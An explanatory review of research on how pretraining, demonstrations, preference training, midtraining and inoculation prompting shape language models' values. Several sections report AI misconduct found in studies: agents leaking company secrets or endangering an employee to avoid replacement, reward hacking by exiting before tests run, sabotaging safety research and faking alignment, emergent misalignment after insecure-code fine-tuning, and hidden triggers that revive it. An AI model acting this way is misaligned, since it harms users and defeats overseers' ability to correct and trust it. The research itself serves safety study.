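Between the small Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. This makes pretraining the most likely source of the difference, although the study does not identify which texts or design choices caused it.

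### A hundred thousand comparisons

The public reward models differ in more than their starting points, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both with the same preference data and settings. The amount of data was of the same order of magnitude as in real projects. They used the Skywork dataset, which has about 77,000 preference pairs, and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

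In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. The Gemma-based model gradually raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered those for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages". But the ranks stabilised about a third of the way through training, and the remaining gap hardly narrowed after that. Because training went through the data twice, the models had not yet seen every pair when the ranks stabilised.

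Larger datasets did narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma. The researchers conclude that mitigating it takes about 100,000 pairs or more, and that the choice of dataset matters little. In a further test, a reward model that started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct preferred communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with Llama did not narrow over 106,000 pairs of training.

Few of these 100,000 pairs can have been about freedom or love, so the result probably doesn't mean that a model's values can withstand 100,000 pieces of contrary evidence. If 100,000 pairs were just enough to offset prior odds of 100 to 1, Bayes' rule would give the average pair a likelihood ratio of only 1.00005. If annotators instead compared the two values directly, and each verdict had the ratio of 4 estimated earlier for human verdicts, four verdicts would be enough. Real networks do not follow this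 arithmetic exactly, but it shows why the number of pairs is a poor measure of how firmly a model holds a value.

Two published reward models still show a clear gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their developers had added a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective, to preserve the language model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues note that the regulariser may also have preserved the bias, so these models are weak evidence that ordinary training would leave such a gap.

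The experiments have other limits. The trained models were small, and they were trained with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a limited correction. Full training might remove the bias faster. The models also gave one-word answers, which are far from a real conversation, although the group's earlier study found similar preferences in answers of up to nine tokens.

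An inherited bias would matter most in the next step, when developers train a language model to earn high scores from the reward model. In penalised training, the language model's prior already influences the result, and a reward model from the same family can add a similar bias to the scores. Developers cannot remove the reward model's bias by lowering β, the strength of the penalty, because a smaller β reduces the prior's influence but magnifies every difference in reward, including those caused by the bias.

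### Which stage sets a model's stances?

Reward models are only one part of post-training, which usually begins with demonstrations. Bhatia and colleagues followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the base model through both stages. They used the measure described earlier to track how often the models' free-form answers were supportive, opposed or neutral on topics such as immigration.

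They fine-tuned the models on one of two popular collections of demonstrations. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers written by an older OpenAI model. With WildChat, the probability that Llama-3-3B gave a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. It came close to its peak after 9% of the training, or about 69,000 conversations, only a fraction of which can have been about immigration. With Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, and support for immigration rose by 15 points.

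The demonstrations explain much of this contrast. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals. The models evidently learned GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking sides, although WildChat was not designed to teach neutrality on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues then continued with preference training on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with 60,908 pairs. They compared three methods:

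- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for the penalised reinforcement learning described earlier.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also measures change relative to the starting model.
- SimPO removes the starting model from the objective and requires the preferred answer to be more probable than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

The models mostly kept the stances they had learned from demonstrations. On UltraFeedback, no stance on abortion shifted by more than 13 points. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, but that understates the shift on climate action, for which support rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

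Their explanation is that the two answers in a standard pair usually take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. They call the difference in stance the value gap. When this gap is close to zero, the comparison is ambiguous feedback about the value, so it does little to change the stance the model learned from the demonstrations.

### When the comparisons are about values

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers with a large value gap. A Qwen model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one in favour of a position and one against it. They made two versions of the data, one with the supportive answer always labelled as preferred and the other with the opposing answer always labelled as preferred.

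The table shows how far training moved the models towards the preferred stance, in percentage points. All the models had first learned from WildChat.

| Topic and preferred stance | Llama 3B, PPO | Llama 3B, SimPO | Llama 3B, DPO | Qwen 4B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −1 | +43 | +84 | +85 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | 0 | +90 | +62 |
| Immigration, support | 0 | +15 | +53 | +56 |
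| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +2 | +46 | +16 |
| Climate action, support | +5 | +24 | +44 | +37 |
| Climate action, oppose | +4 | +2 | +57 | +8 |

With DPO, the Llama model came to support or oppose abortion in nearly all its answers, depending on which stance the labels favored. The dataset averages only about 860 pairs per topic, but it had far more effect than 60,908 ordinary pairs. The earlier stances had evidently survived for some reason other than a shortage of examples.

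The model's starting point still mattered. The same pairs raised opposition to climate action by 57 points in Llama but by only 8 in Qwen, which moved mostly from support to neutrality. With SimPO, Llama shifted towards support on all three topics but barely towards opposition. A developer who trained a model in only one direction could badly misjudge how easy it is to change.

The comparison between methods is less clear. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. They attribute SimPO's modest effect to its margin, because training largely stops once the preferred answer is far enough ahead. But they also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO, so some of DPO's larger effect may come from larger updates.

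PPO's effect may also depend on the earlier demonstrations. For models fine-tuned on Alpaca, the paper reports identical shifts for Llama and Qwen, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. If the figures are right for either model, PPO moved one of that model's stances by 54 points, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that PPO largely preserves what a model learned before.

### Honesty against kindness

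A stance on one topic is a simple target, but many everyday decisions require balancing several values. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, using a situation much like that of the assistant that comments on other people's work. Someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The model picks one of eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

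The researchers fitted the choices with a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech. The probability of a reply u, given the true rating s, is

P(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × presentation]).

Information measures how well a listener could infer the true rating from the reply. Kindness measures how favourable a rating the listener would infer. Presentation measures how clearly the reply conveys the mix of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The three weights describe how the speaker trades off these goals, and α describes how consistently the speaker picks the best reply. People who want to be both honest and kind often call a bad cake "not amazing", which is informative but saves face.

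Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using either PPO or DPO, for a total of eight combinations. The weights the models placed on information, kindness and presentation changed most in the first quarter of preference training. UltraFeedback, whose ratings reward truthfulness, raised the weight on information more than HH-RLHF did, and HH-RLHF raised the weight on kindness. But with every pairing of dataset and training method, Qwen's weight on information stayed higher than Llama's, and its weight on presentation stayed lower.

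The main exception was the mix of honesty and kindness that the models projected. With PPO, it converged to about 0.7 in all four combinations, on a scale where 1 is purely informative. With DPO, Qwen moved close to 1, while Llama stayed more balanced. The convergence under PPO could be explained by the reward model that all the PPO runs shared, which started from Llama 3 and was trained partly on both datasets.

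The persistence of these differences need not contradict the finding that demonstrations set a model's stances, because the experiments varied different things. Bhatia and colleagues gave the same base model different demonstrations and saw its stances diverge. Murthy and colleagues, like Christian and colleagues, gave different models the same feedback and saw some differences remain. Those models had already been through their developers' post-training, so some of the remaining differences may come from earlier demonstrations. The probabilities in the pretrained models suggest that the differences over love and freedom began before post-training, but there is no such test for honesty and kindness.

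### Learning from one problem

Reinforcement learning on mathematics provides a more extreme case of limited feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single algebra problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems instead raised it to 75.2%.

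Training on the sail problem also improved accuracy in geometry and number theory, which one problem cannot teach. The model could already do most of the sail problem before training. It usually found the right steps, though it sometimes got the final cube root wrong. The training seems to have made the model use abilities it already had. Part of the improvement came from learning to present its answers in the expected format.

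The phrase "one example" also understates the amount of training. The model attempted the problem 1,024 times at every step, more than a million times in total, and received a reward for each correct attempt. By the end, its solutions to the sail problem were multilingual gibberish mixed with correct calculations, but its answers to the test problems were still readable and accurate.

The researchers then changed which answer earned the reward. The exact answer is about 12.7, though the dataset gives 12.8.

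| Answer that earned the reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| 12.8, the dataset's answer | 74.8% |
| 12.7, the more precise answer | 73.4% |
| 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| 929725, a wrong answer it practically never gives | 64.4% |
| None, with training only to vary its output | 63.4% |

More than 27 points of improvement required no reward. Correct rewards added about 10 more, and rewards for a plausible mistake reduced the improvement. The feedback therefore had an effect, but a smaller one than the overall gain suggests.

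The same method improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct much less. Wang and colleagues raised its accuracy from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem and to 43.2% with all 1,209 problems. Both models did about as well with a small number of examples as with the full set.

### Why would random rewards help?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, so the reward carried no information. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Only certain models improved in this way.

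*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits each training update. With a 20% limit, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved by a fifth of its previous value. A token at 10% can reach 12% or 8% before the limit applies. A token at 90% cannot rise by a fifth, since that would exceed 100%, so the limit restrains it only when it falls. Because random rewards push in both directions, the likely token gains on average. Training then amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. In this Qwen model, that included reasoning in code, which correlated with correct answers. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers with such code rose from about 65% to over 90%.

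Other researchers dispute this account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping mainly makes a model's output less varied and does not explain the gains. It argues instead that training on random rewards does less damage to a more accurate model, which produces fewer wrong answers to reinforce. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination (Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining). *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for a mechanism inside the network that switches it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it assumes part of what it needs to show, because it treats the questions that the model gets right only after training as leaked. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the size of the gains, because several papers compared their trained models with starting models that would have scored higher with a better prompt.

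The most recent experiments suggest that none of these explanations is complete. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Olmo 2 saved at different points in its training on newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model cannot have memorised. At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. After only 5 billion tokens of midtraining, which included more task-focused text, the model solved 13.5%, and random rewards raised this by an average of 26.8 points.

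Mao and colleagues also trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. On answers from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points and the later one gained 4.5. On answers from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. Both versions learned from the same answers, so the quality of the answers cannot explain the difference. Something in the later version's weights made it respond more strongly to the same answers and rewards.

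However, random rewards do not reliably bring out a model's best abilities. At the 5-billion-token point, four of the eight runs accounted for most of the average gain. Across twelve versions from midtraining, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10.

### From mathematics to values

A random reward is equally likely to follow a right or a wrong answer (a likelihood ratio of 1), so an ideal Bayesian learner would ignore it. Training on it still changes a network, in a direction that depends on the network's existing tendencies, the prompt and the training algorithm. The same could happen with values. If a developer trained an assistant with a reward unrelated to frankness, the assistant might still become more consistently gentle because it was already gentle most of the time.

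None of the mathematics experiments tested this. In mathematics, amplifying a habit can raise accuracy if the habit happens to lead to correct answers, and a test can detect the improvement. Values have no equivalent score, and a model that expresses its default values more often may be no closer to what anyone wants. Results also varied widely between models and runs, so predicting which habits would grow is risky.

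The arithmetic experiments confirm that a network's behaviour before training may not fully reveal its prior. Two versions of Olmo 2 each solved 3.5% of the problems before training, but after training with the same correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Two assistants that give the same answers to moral questions today could likewise need very different amounts of feedback to change.

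## When the examples fit several values, what decides which one is learned?

Suppose developers want an assistant to favour things that ordinary people can afford, but all their demonstrations are about cheese. In one, the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. Such choices fit a preference for affordable products, a preference for American products, or just a taste in cheese. This is ambiguous feedback, and more conversations about cheese would not show which preference the developers intend. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used this situation to test whether developers can choose which preference a model acquires by changing what it learns before the demonstrations.

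A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. Li and colleagues wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences but different reasons for them, affordability in one and support for America in the other. They generated a large set of documents discussing each spec, midtrained one copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on each set, and then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

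The experiment isolates the prior because both models started from the same network and saw the same demonstrations, and only the documents differed. The cheese conversations are equally likely under either value, so they don't change the odds set by the documents.

Even though the conversations fit both values equally well, they can still strengthen whichever one the documents favour. Suppose that after the affordability documents, a learner assigns a probability of 30% to a preference for affordable things, 1% to a preference for American things and 69% to having no consistent tastes. If the conversations are ten times as probable under either value as under no consistent tastes, the three probabilities become 79%, 3% and 18%.

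### Does midtraining simply teach the value?

The cheese conversations helped teach the models to value affordability or America, beyond what the documents taught directly. Li and colleagues checked this with models that received the documents and general instruction training but no cheese conversations. These models expressed the intended value less than the models that also received the conversations.

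Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, applied a stricter test to six models. They reproduced the experiment as closely as the published materials allowed and calculated

interaction = (both − conversations only) − (documents only − neither),

where each term is the rate at which a model expresses the value after that training. If the documents simply teach the value, they add the same amount with or without the conversations, and the interaction is zero. A positive result means that the documents also change what the model learns from the conversations.

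The interaction was clearly positive for six of the twelve combinations of model and value, marginal for one and indistinguishable from zero for five. For Llama, it was 0.16 for America and −0.04 for affordability, while for Mistral's Nemo model it was 0.01 and 0.20. Three models gave stronger pro-American answers after training on the America documents without the cheese conversations than with them. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of this variation may be noise.

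The sceptic is therefore partly right. Documents often teach a value directly, and they also change how a model generalises from ambiguous examples only about half the time. But in both cases the documents favour one value over the other, which the cheese conversations cannot do.

### From cheese to harmful actions

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking company secrets or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why good ends do not justify harmful means. The training demonstrations were single chat exchanges without tools or emails, so the test was very different from them.

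The table shows how often the models acted harmfully. Both were instruction-tuned at the start. The figures in brackets are from Baines and colleagues, who re-tested the original models and the trained versions that Li and colleagues released.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond instruction tuning | 68% (67%) | 54% (51%) |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% (48%) | 14% (14%) |
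| Midtraining, then demonstrations with written reasoning | 5% (3%) | 7% (11%) |

Midtraining alone achieved much less than midtraining combined with demonstrations. With midtraining, even demonstrations without reasoning worked better than demonstrations with reasoning did on their own.

Next, Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the midtraining documents at 41 million tokens. On Qwen2.5, midtrained models needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach similar results. On Qwen3, they needed about 60 times fewer without reasoning and 10 times fewer with it. Written reasoning may resolve some of the same ambiguity as midtraining, which would explain the smaller reduction. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions even without midtraining, so the test could no longer detect a difference between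 the two approaches. This part of the study used only one training run per condition.

This sample efficiency comes from a better prior. It saves demonstrations rather than data as a whole, since the developer first has to write 41 million tokens of documents. The prior should also make the opposite behaviour harder to learn, and Baines and colleagues found that it did. When they replaced 2% of the demonstrations for Qwen2.5 with examples that violated the spec, harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% in the midtrained model, compared with 65% in the model without midtraining. When they replaced 20%, the midtrained model's rate of harmful actions returned to 67%, where it had been before any of this training.

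Li and colleagues had reported a flatter curve for the same kind of test, but theirs had little room to rise because it started at about 50% harmful actions with no conflicting examples. Elsewhere, however, they report 5% for the same training.

### A few examples that disagree

Baines and colleagues invented a job that a model could do from either of two motives. The model assigns crews to trading ships, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a charter that ranks crews by qualifications and fairness and never mentions price. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a base model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens that included documents about one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments for which both motives recommend the same crew. When the motives recommended different crews, the model trained on charter documents followed the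 charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 (2%) of the assignments with ones that favoured the other motive. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. Baines and colleagues conclude that the effects of midtraining are brittle.

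This is less surprising than the 2% figure makes it look. The other 98% of the assignments fit both motives equally well, so all the demonstrations that could distinguish the motives favored the same one. A fall from 90% to 13% shifts the odds by a factor of about 60, which is a factor of only 1.025 for each of the 164 examples. A Bayesian learner with a strong prior could easily move this far, although a choice rate only roughly approximates the probability of a motive.

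The practical problem is still serious, because real training data contain mistakes and mixed signals. The damage may also not show in ordinary conversation. After the conflicting examples, the charter model had largely stopped following the charter, but it discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The training method also affects which value is learned. In a Gemma model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with demonstrations, but by only 8 with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous assignments without written reasoning. All the models given this reinforcement learning came to favour the cheapest crew by a small majority, possibly because of an inductive bias towards simple rules, since comparing prices is much easier than applying the charter. In versions that reasoned first, the charter model sometimes quoted the charter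 and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

### Rules, reasons and missing cases

If the documents guide how a model interprets its examples, their content should matter. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for each, and the third split each rule into many detailed ones. The second and third were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for all three.

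Both longer specs reduced harmful actions. The spec with reasons was better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, this fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the reasons. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 2% and 0%, respectively. A short rule is ambiguous because it covers cases its author never considered, and a reason helps to settle those cases. Baines and colleagues report that *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that examples explaining why a response is right work better than examples that only show the response.

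Descriptions and reasons may not be enough, however. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the demonstrations, so a model could learn them only from the midtraining documents. In GLM-4.5-Air, midtraining raised compliance with these clauses from 19% to 53%. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model improved less, from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed the two clauses in use with general descriptions of the clauses.

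In a second experiment, the researchers midtrained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then fine-tuned the models on demonstrations of four of the rules and left out four others. As fine-tuning went on, the models used the omitted rules less. The size principle offers one possible explanation. If programs in the language never use a feature, the simplest inference is that the language doesn't have it. A developer who demonstrates only some of a model's intended values could weaken the rest in the same way.

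Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried midtraining on a much more capable model, Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers started from a list of desirable traits and wrote documents about a Gemini with those traits, along with chat demonstrations. They then tested the model in situations unlike the training data, such as playing a therapist to a client with delusions. Demonstrations improved the results on all four safety tests. Midtraining improved the results on most of the tests, often adding to the gain from demonstrations.

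The team went many weeks without a positive result, and early versions often lost general abilities. Midtrained models could also list the traits the developer wanted before they reliably showed them in conversation.

It is easy to write ambiguous examples by accident, as the team did. To teach the model when to ask for clarification, they wrote examples in which a user's request was unclear and the assistant asked what the user meant. Each example was sensible, but together they fitted "always ask" as well as "ask when the request is unclear". The model learned to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Examples of clear requests answered directly would have ruled out "always ask", and the team found that mixing in standard training data helped with such problems.

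### What pretraining has already linked

Developers do not write special documents for most of the values a model might learn. For those values, which interpretation the model learns depends on associations it already has. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested this with a theory from psychotherapy, which holds that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes how a person reacts to, explains and copes with events.

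The researchers trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned reactions that reflected one of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. These examples could have taught a model certain phrases, a gloomy or cheerful tone, or the belief behind the reactions. The test presented everyday situations with six replies, one for each belief, and covered things the training had left out, such as how the model explains events and what it remembers. Models chose the reply that matched their trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 17%.

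A change in tone explains only part of this. If the models had learned only to be negative, each of the three negative beliefs would have received 33% of the negative choices. Instead, the trained belief received 46% to 52% of the choices with the same tone. The exception was "unlovable", where training increased the choice of "worthless" replies more than "unlovable" ones. Training on neutral reactions did not produce the shift.

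The effects reached beyond conversation about feelings. Models trained to react as if they were incapable answered "I don't know" to factual questions that they had answered correctly. They did this three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. The size of the shift also depended on how the examples were framed. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 22 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Wu and colleagues did not trace the source of these associations, but it is most likely pretraining, because human writing is full of people whose reactions, explanations and habits fit together. These are beliefs about the self rather than values, but they show how a narrow set of examples can teach a model a whole pattern of behavior.

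Pretraining text also contains a great deal about AI, including films and research papers about machines that deceive people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) measured the influence of such text by training four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. In two of the models, about 1% of the training data consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well or badly in difficult situations. The researchers then asked the models to choose between a good and a harmful action as an AI assistant. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful one.

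| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The first column partly measures direct teaching, since thousands of documents covered scenarios similar to each question. The second column is better evidence of generalisation, although the questions have the same format. With two options, 45% is close to chance, so the model trained on ordinary text may have had no clear tendency rather than a harmful one.

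Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with about two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added good examples still chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model with added bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that post-training may suppress a behaviour more easily when the model already represents it clearly. If so, bad examples in pretraining raise the prior for bad behaviour but also make that behaviour easier to suppress later.

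When the researchers added the documents only in a final billion tokens of training, the post-trained model chose harmful actions 15% of the time, close to the 13% rate when the documents were included throughout. A small amount of well-targeted text can therefore change a model's early tendencies even after a large amount of pretraining.

Results from a larger model are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested a model similar in size to o4-mini, which was midtrained on 230,000 of the same documents and then trained to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, with no safety training. On the original questions, the good documents still led to better choices than the bad ones, but the gap was smaller. On more realistic chat tests, both kinds of document mostly produced similar results, and both matched or beat the model without them.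 On tests with tools, the averages of all three models did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made safety more salient. If so, their effect on the chat tests has little to do with whether the AI systems they describe behave well.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Developers can also leave the model's prior alone and change what the examples are evidence of. Inoculation prompting does this by adding, during training, an instruction that requests the bad behaviour. For instance, developers might train a model on examples of insecure code with an instruction to write insecure code. They then remove the instruction before people use the model.

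A calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a malicious assistant would write insecure code in 90% of cases and a well-meaning one in 1%. An example of insecure code then favours malice by 90 to 1. If the user asks for insecure code, the malicious assistant might write it in 95% of cases and an obliging one in 80%. The same example now favours malice by only 1.2 to 1, and ten such examples shift the odds by less than a factor of six.

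This explanation requires the model to connect the instruction with the behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, found that instructions work better if they elicit the bad behaviour more strongly before training. That fits the calculation, but a more mechanical explanation is that when the instruction already produces the behaviour, training doesn't need to change the weights as much.

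The best-known application concerns reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning in programming environments that allowed such cheating. As Jose and Stastny recount in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models learned to cheat and then also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned. This was the most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested.

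The result has replicated, but not in every study. Jose and Stastny gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt became more misaligned, while those that learned to cheat with one scored about the same on misalignment as models that never cheated. Golechha and colleagues also tried to replicate the result and found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

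Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents.

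The same method worked when the researchers used it to create a new association. A model first trained on documents describing reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences gave such moral reasons much more often after it learned to cheat. Learning to cheat without these documents had no such effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add new associations more easily than override old ones, such as a link from pretraining between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one training environment, and more text might work better.

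In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a new token so that it would carry no old associations. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only when this token marks a special testing mode. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in the prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not midtrained on the documents. Misalignment on other tests was also lower, at 17% compared with 41%. The model still picked up harmless features of the examples, such as answering in German.

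Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice even more than the new method, and did about as well on the other tests. The new method also did not work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Still, its success with a blank token fits Jose and Stastny's distinction, because the token had no earlier meaning for the documents to overcome.

Inoculated models still learn the bad behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, found that the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back in models trained on insecure code. Even a prompt that only mentioned writing code had some effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*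 (2026) found that prompts revived the behaviour most when they put the network in an internal state similar to the one during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the effect better than similarity of wording. A safety test that uses only ordinary prompts could therefore miss behaviour that an unrelated-looking prompt would bring out.

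## Why do a few narrow examples change a model's values broadly?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to people who needed money and argued for wiping out humanity.

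This is emergent misalignment, an extreme case of learning from ambiguous examples. The 6,000 answers fit the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "harm people whenever you can" equally well. The size principle should favor the narrow rule, because 6,000 examples that are all about code would be a strange coincidence if the rule covered everything. But fine-tuning usually doesn't use this evidence. It trains the network to predict the answers and not the questions, so explaining why every question is about code doesn't reduce its training loss. Given the questions, both rules predict the same answers, so the choice between them must depend on something other than the examples.

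### Ruling out simpler explanations

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI. GPT-4o stayed aligned when they trained it on secure answers to the same coding requests, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. They also generated wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Training on wrong advice in any of these areas made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice for the same questions did not.

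The apparent purpose of the examples matters too. In the original experiments, models did not become broadly misaligned when the prompts explained that the insecure code was for teaching, as Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*.

The loss of safety training during fine-tuning does not fully explain the effect. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the same training made the ordinary version. Lost safety training may still contribute, because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some broad misalignment even after training on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions, though the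 most downvoted answers caused more.

How often a model misbehaves depends on the model, the data and the test. Paulo and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that had already been fine-tuned on demonstrations and trained it on bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. Such rates are hard to compare across studies. Domingues and colleagues point out that most studies use few questions, that the choice of judge and threshold changes the rate, and that a model may look misaligned because it has become less capable. When they tested eight open models on 13 datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways.

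### How few examples are enough?

Paulo and colleagues varied the amount of bad career advice. The table shows the results for Olmo 3, with the number of weight updates calculated from their batch size of 16.

| Training data | Updates | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples, once | 369 | about 45% |
| 295 random examples, once | 19 | slightly more than with all 5,900 |
| 59 examples, once | 4 | little |
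| The 59 most influential examples, repeated | 369 | most of the full effect |
| The 59 least influential examples, repeated | 369 | hardly any |

About 300 examples were enough, and 59 well-chosen ones were nearly enough. The single pass over 59 examples probably failed because it was so short. The updates grew gradually over the first ten steps, so training ended before they reached full size.

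The researchers identified the influential examples by comparing gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the weights. An example counts as influential if it would push them in the same direction as training the model to make its harmful test answers more probable. The most influential examples differed between model families, although every model became misaligned on the same data, so an example's influence depends partly on the model being trained.

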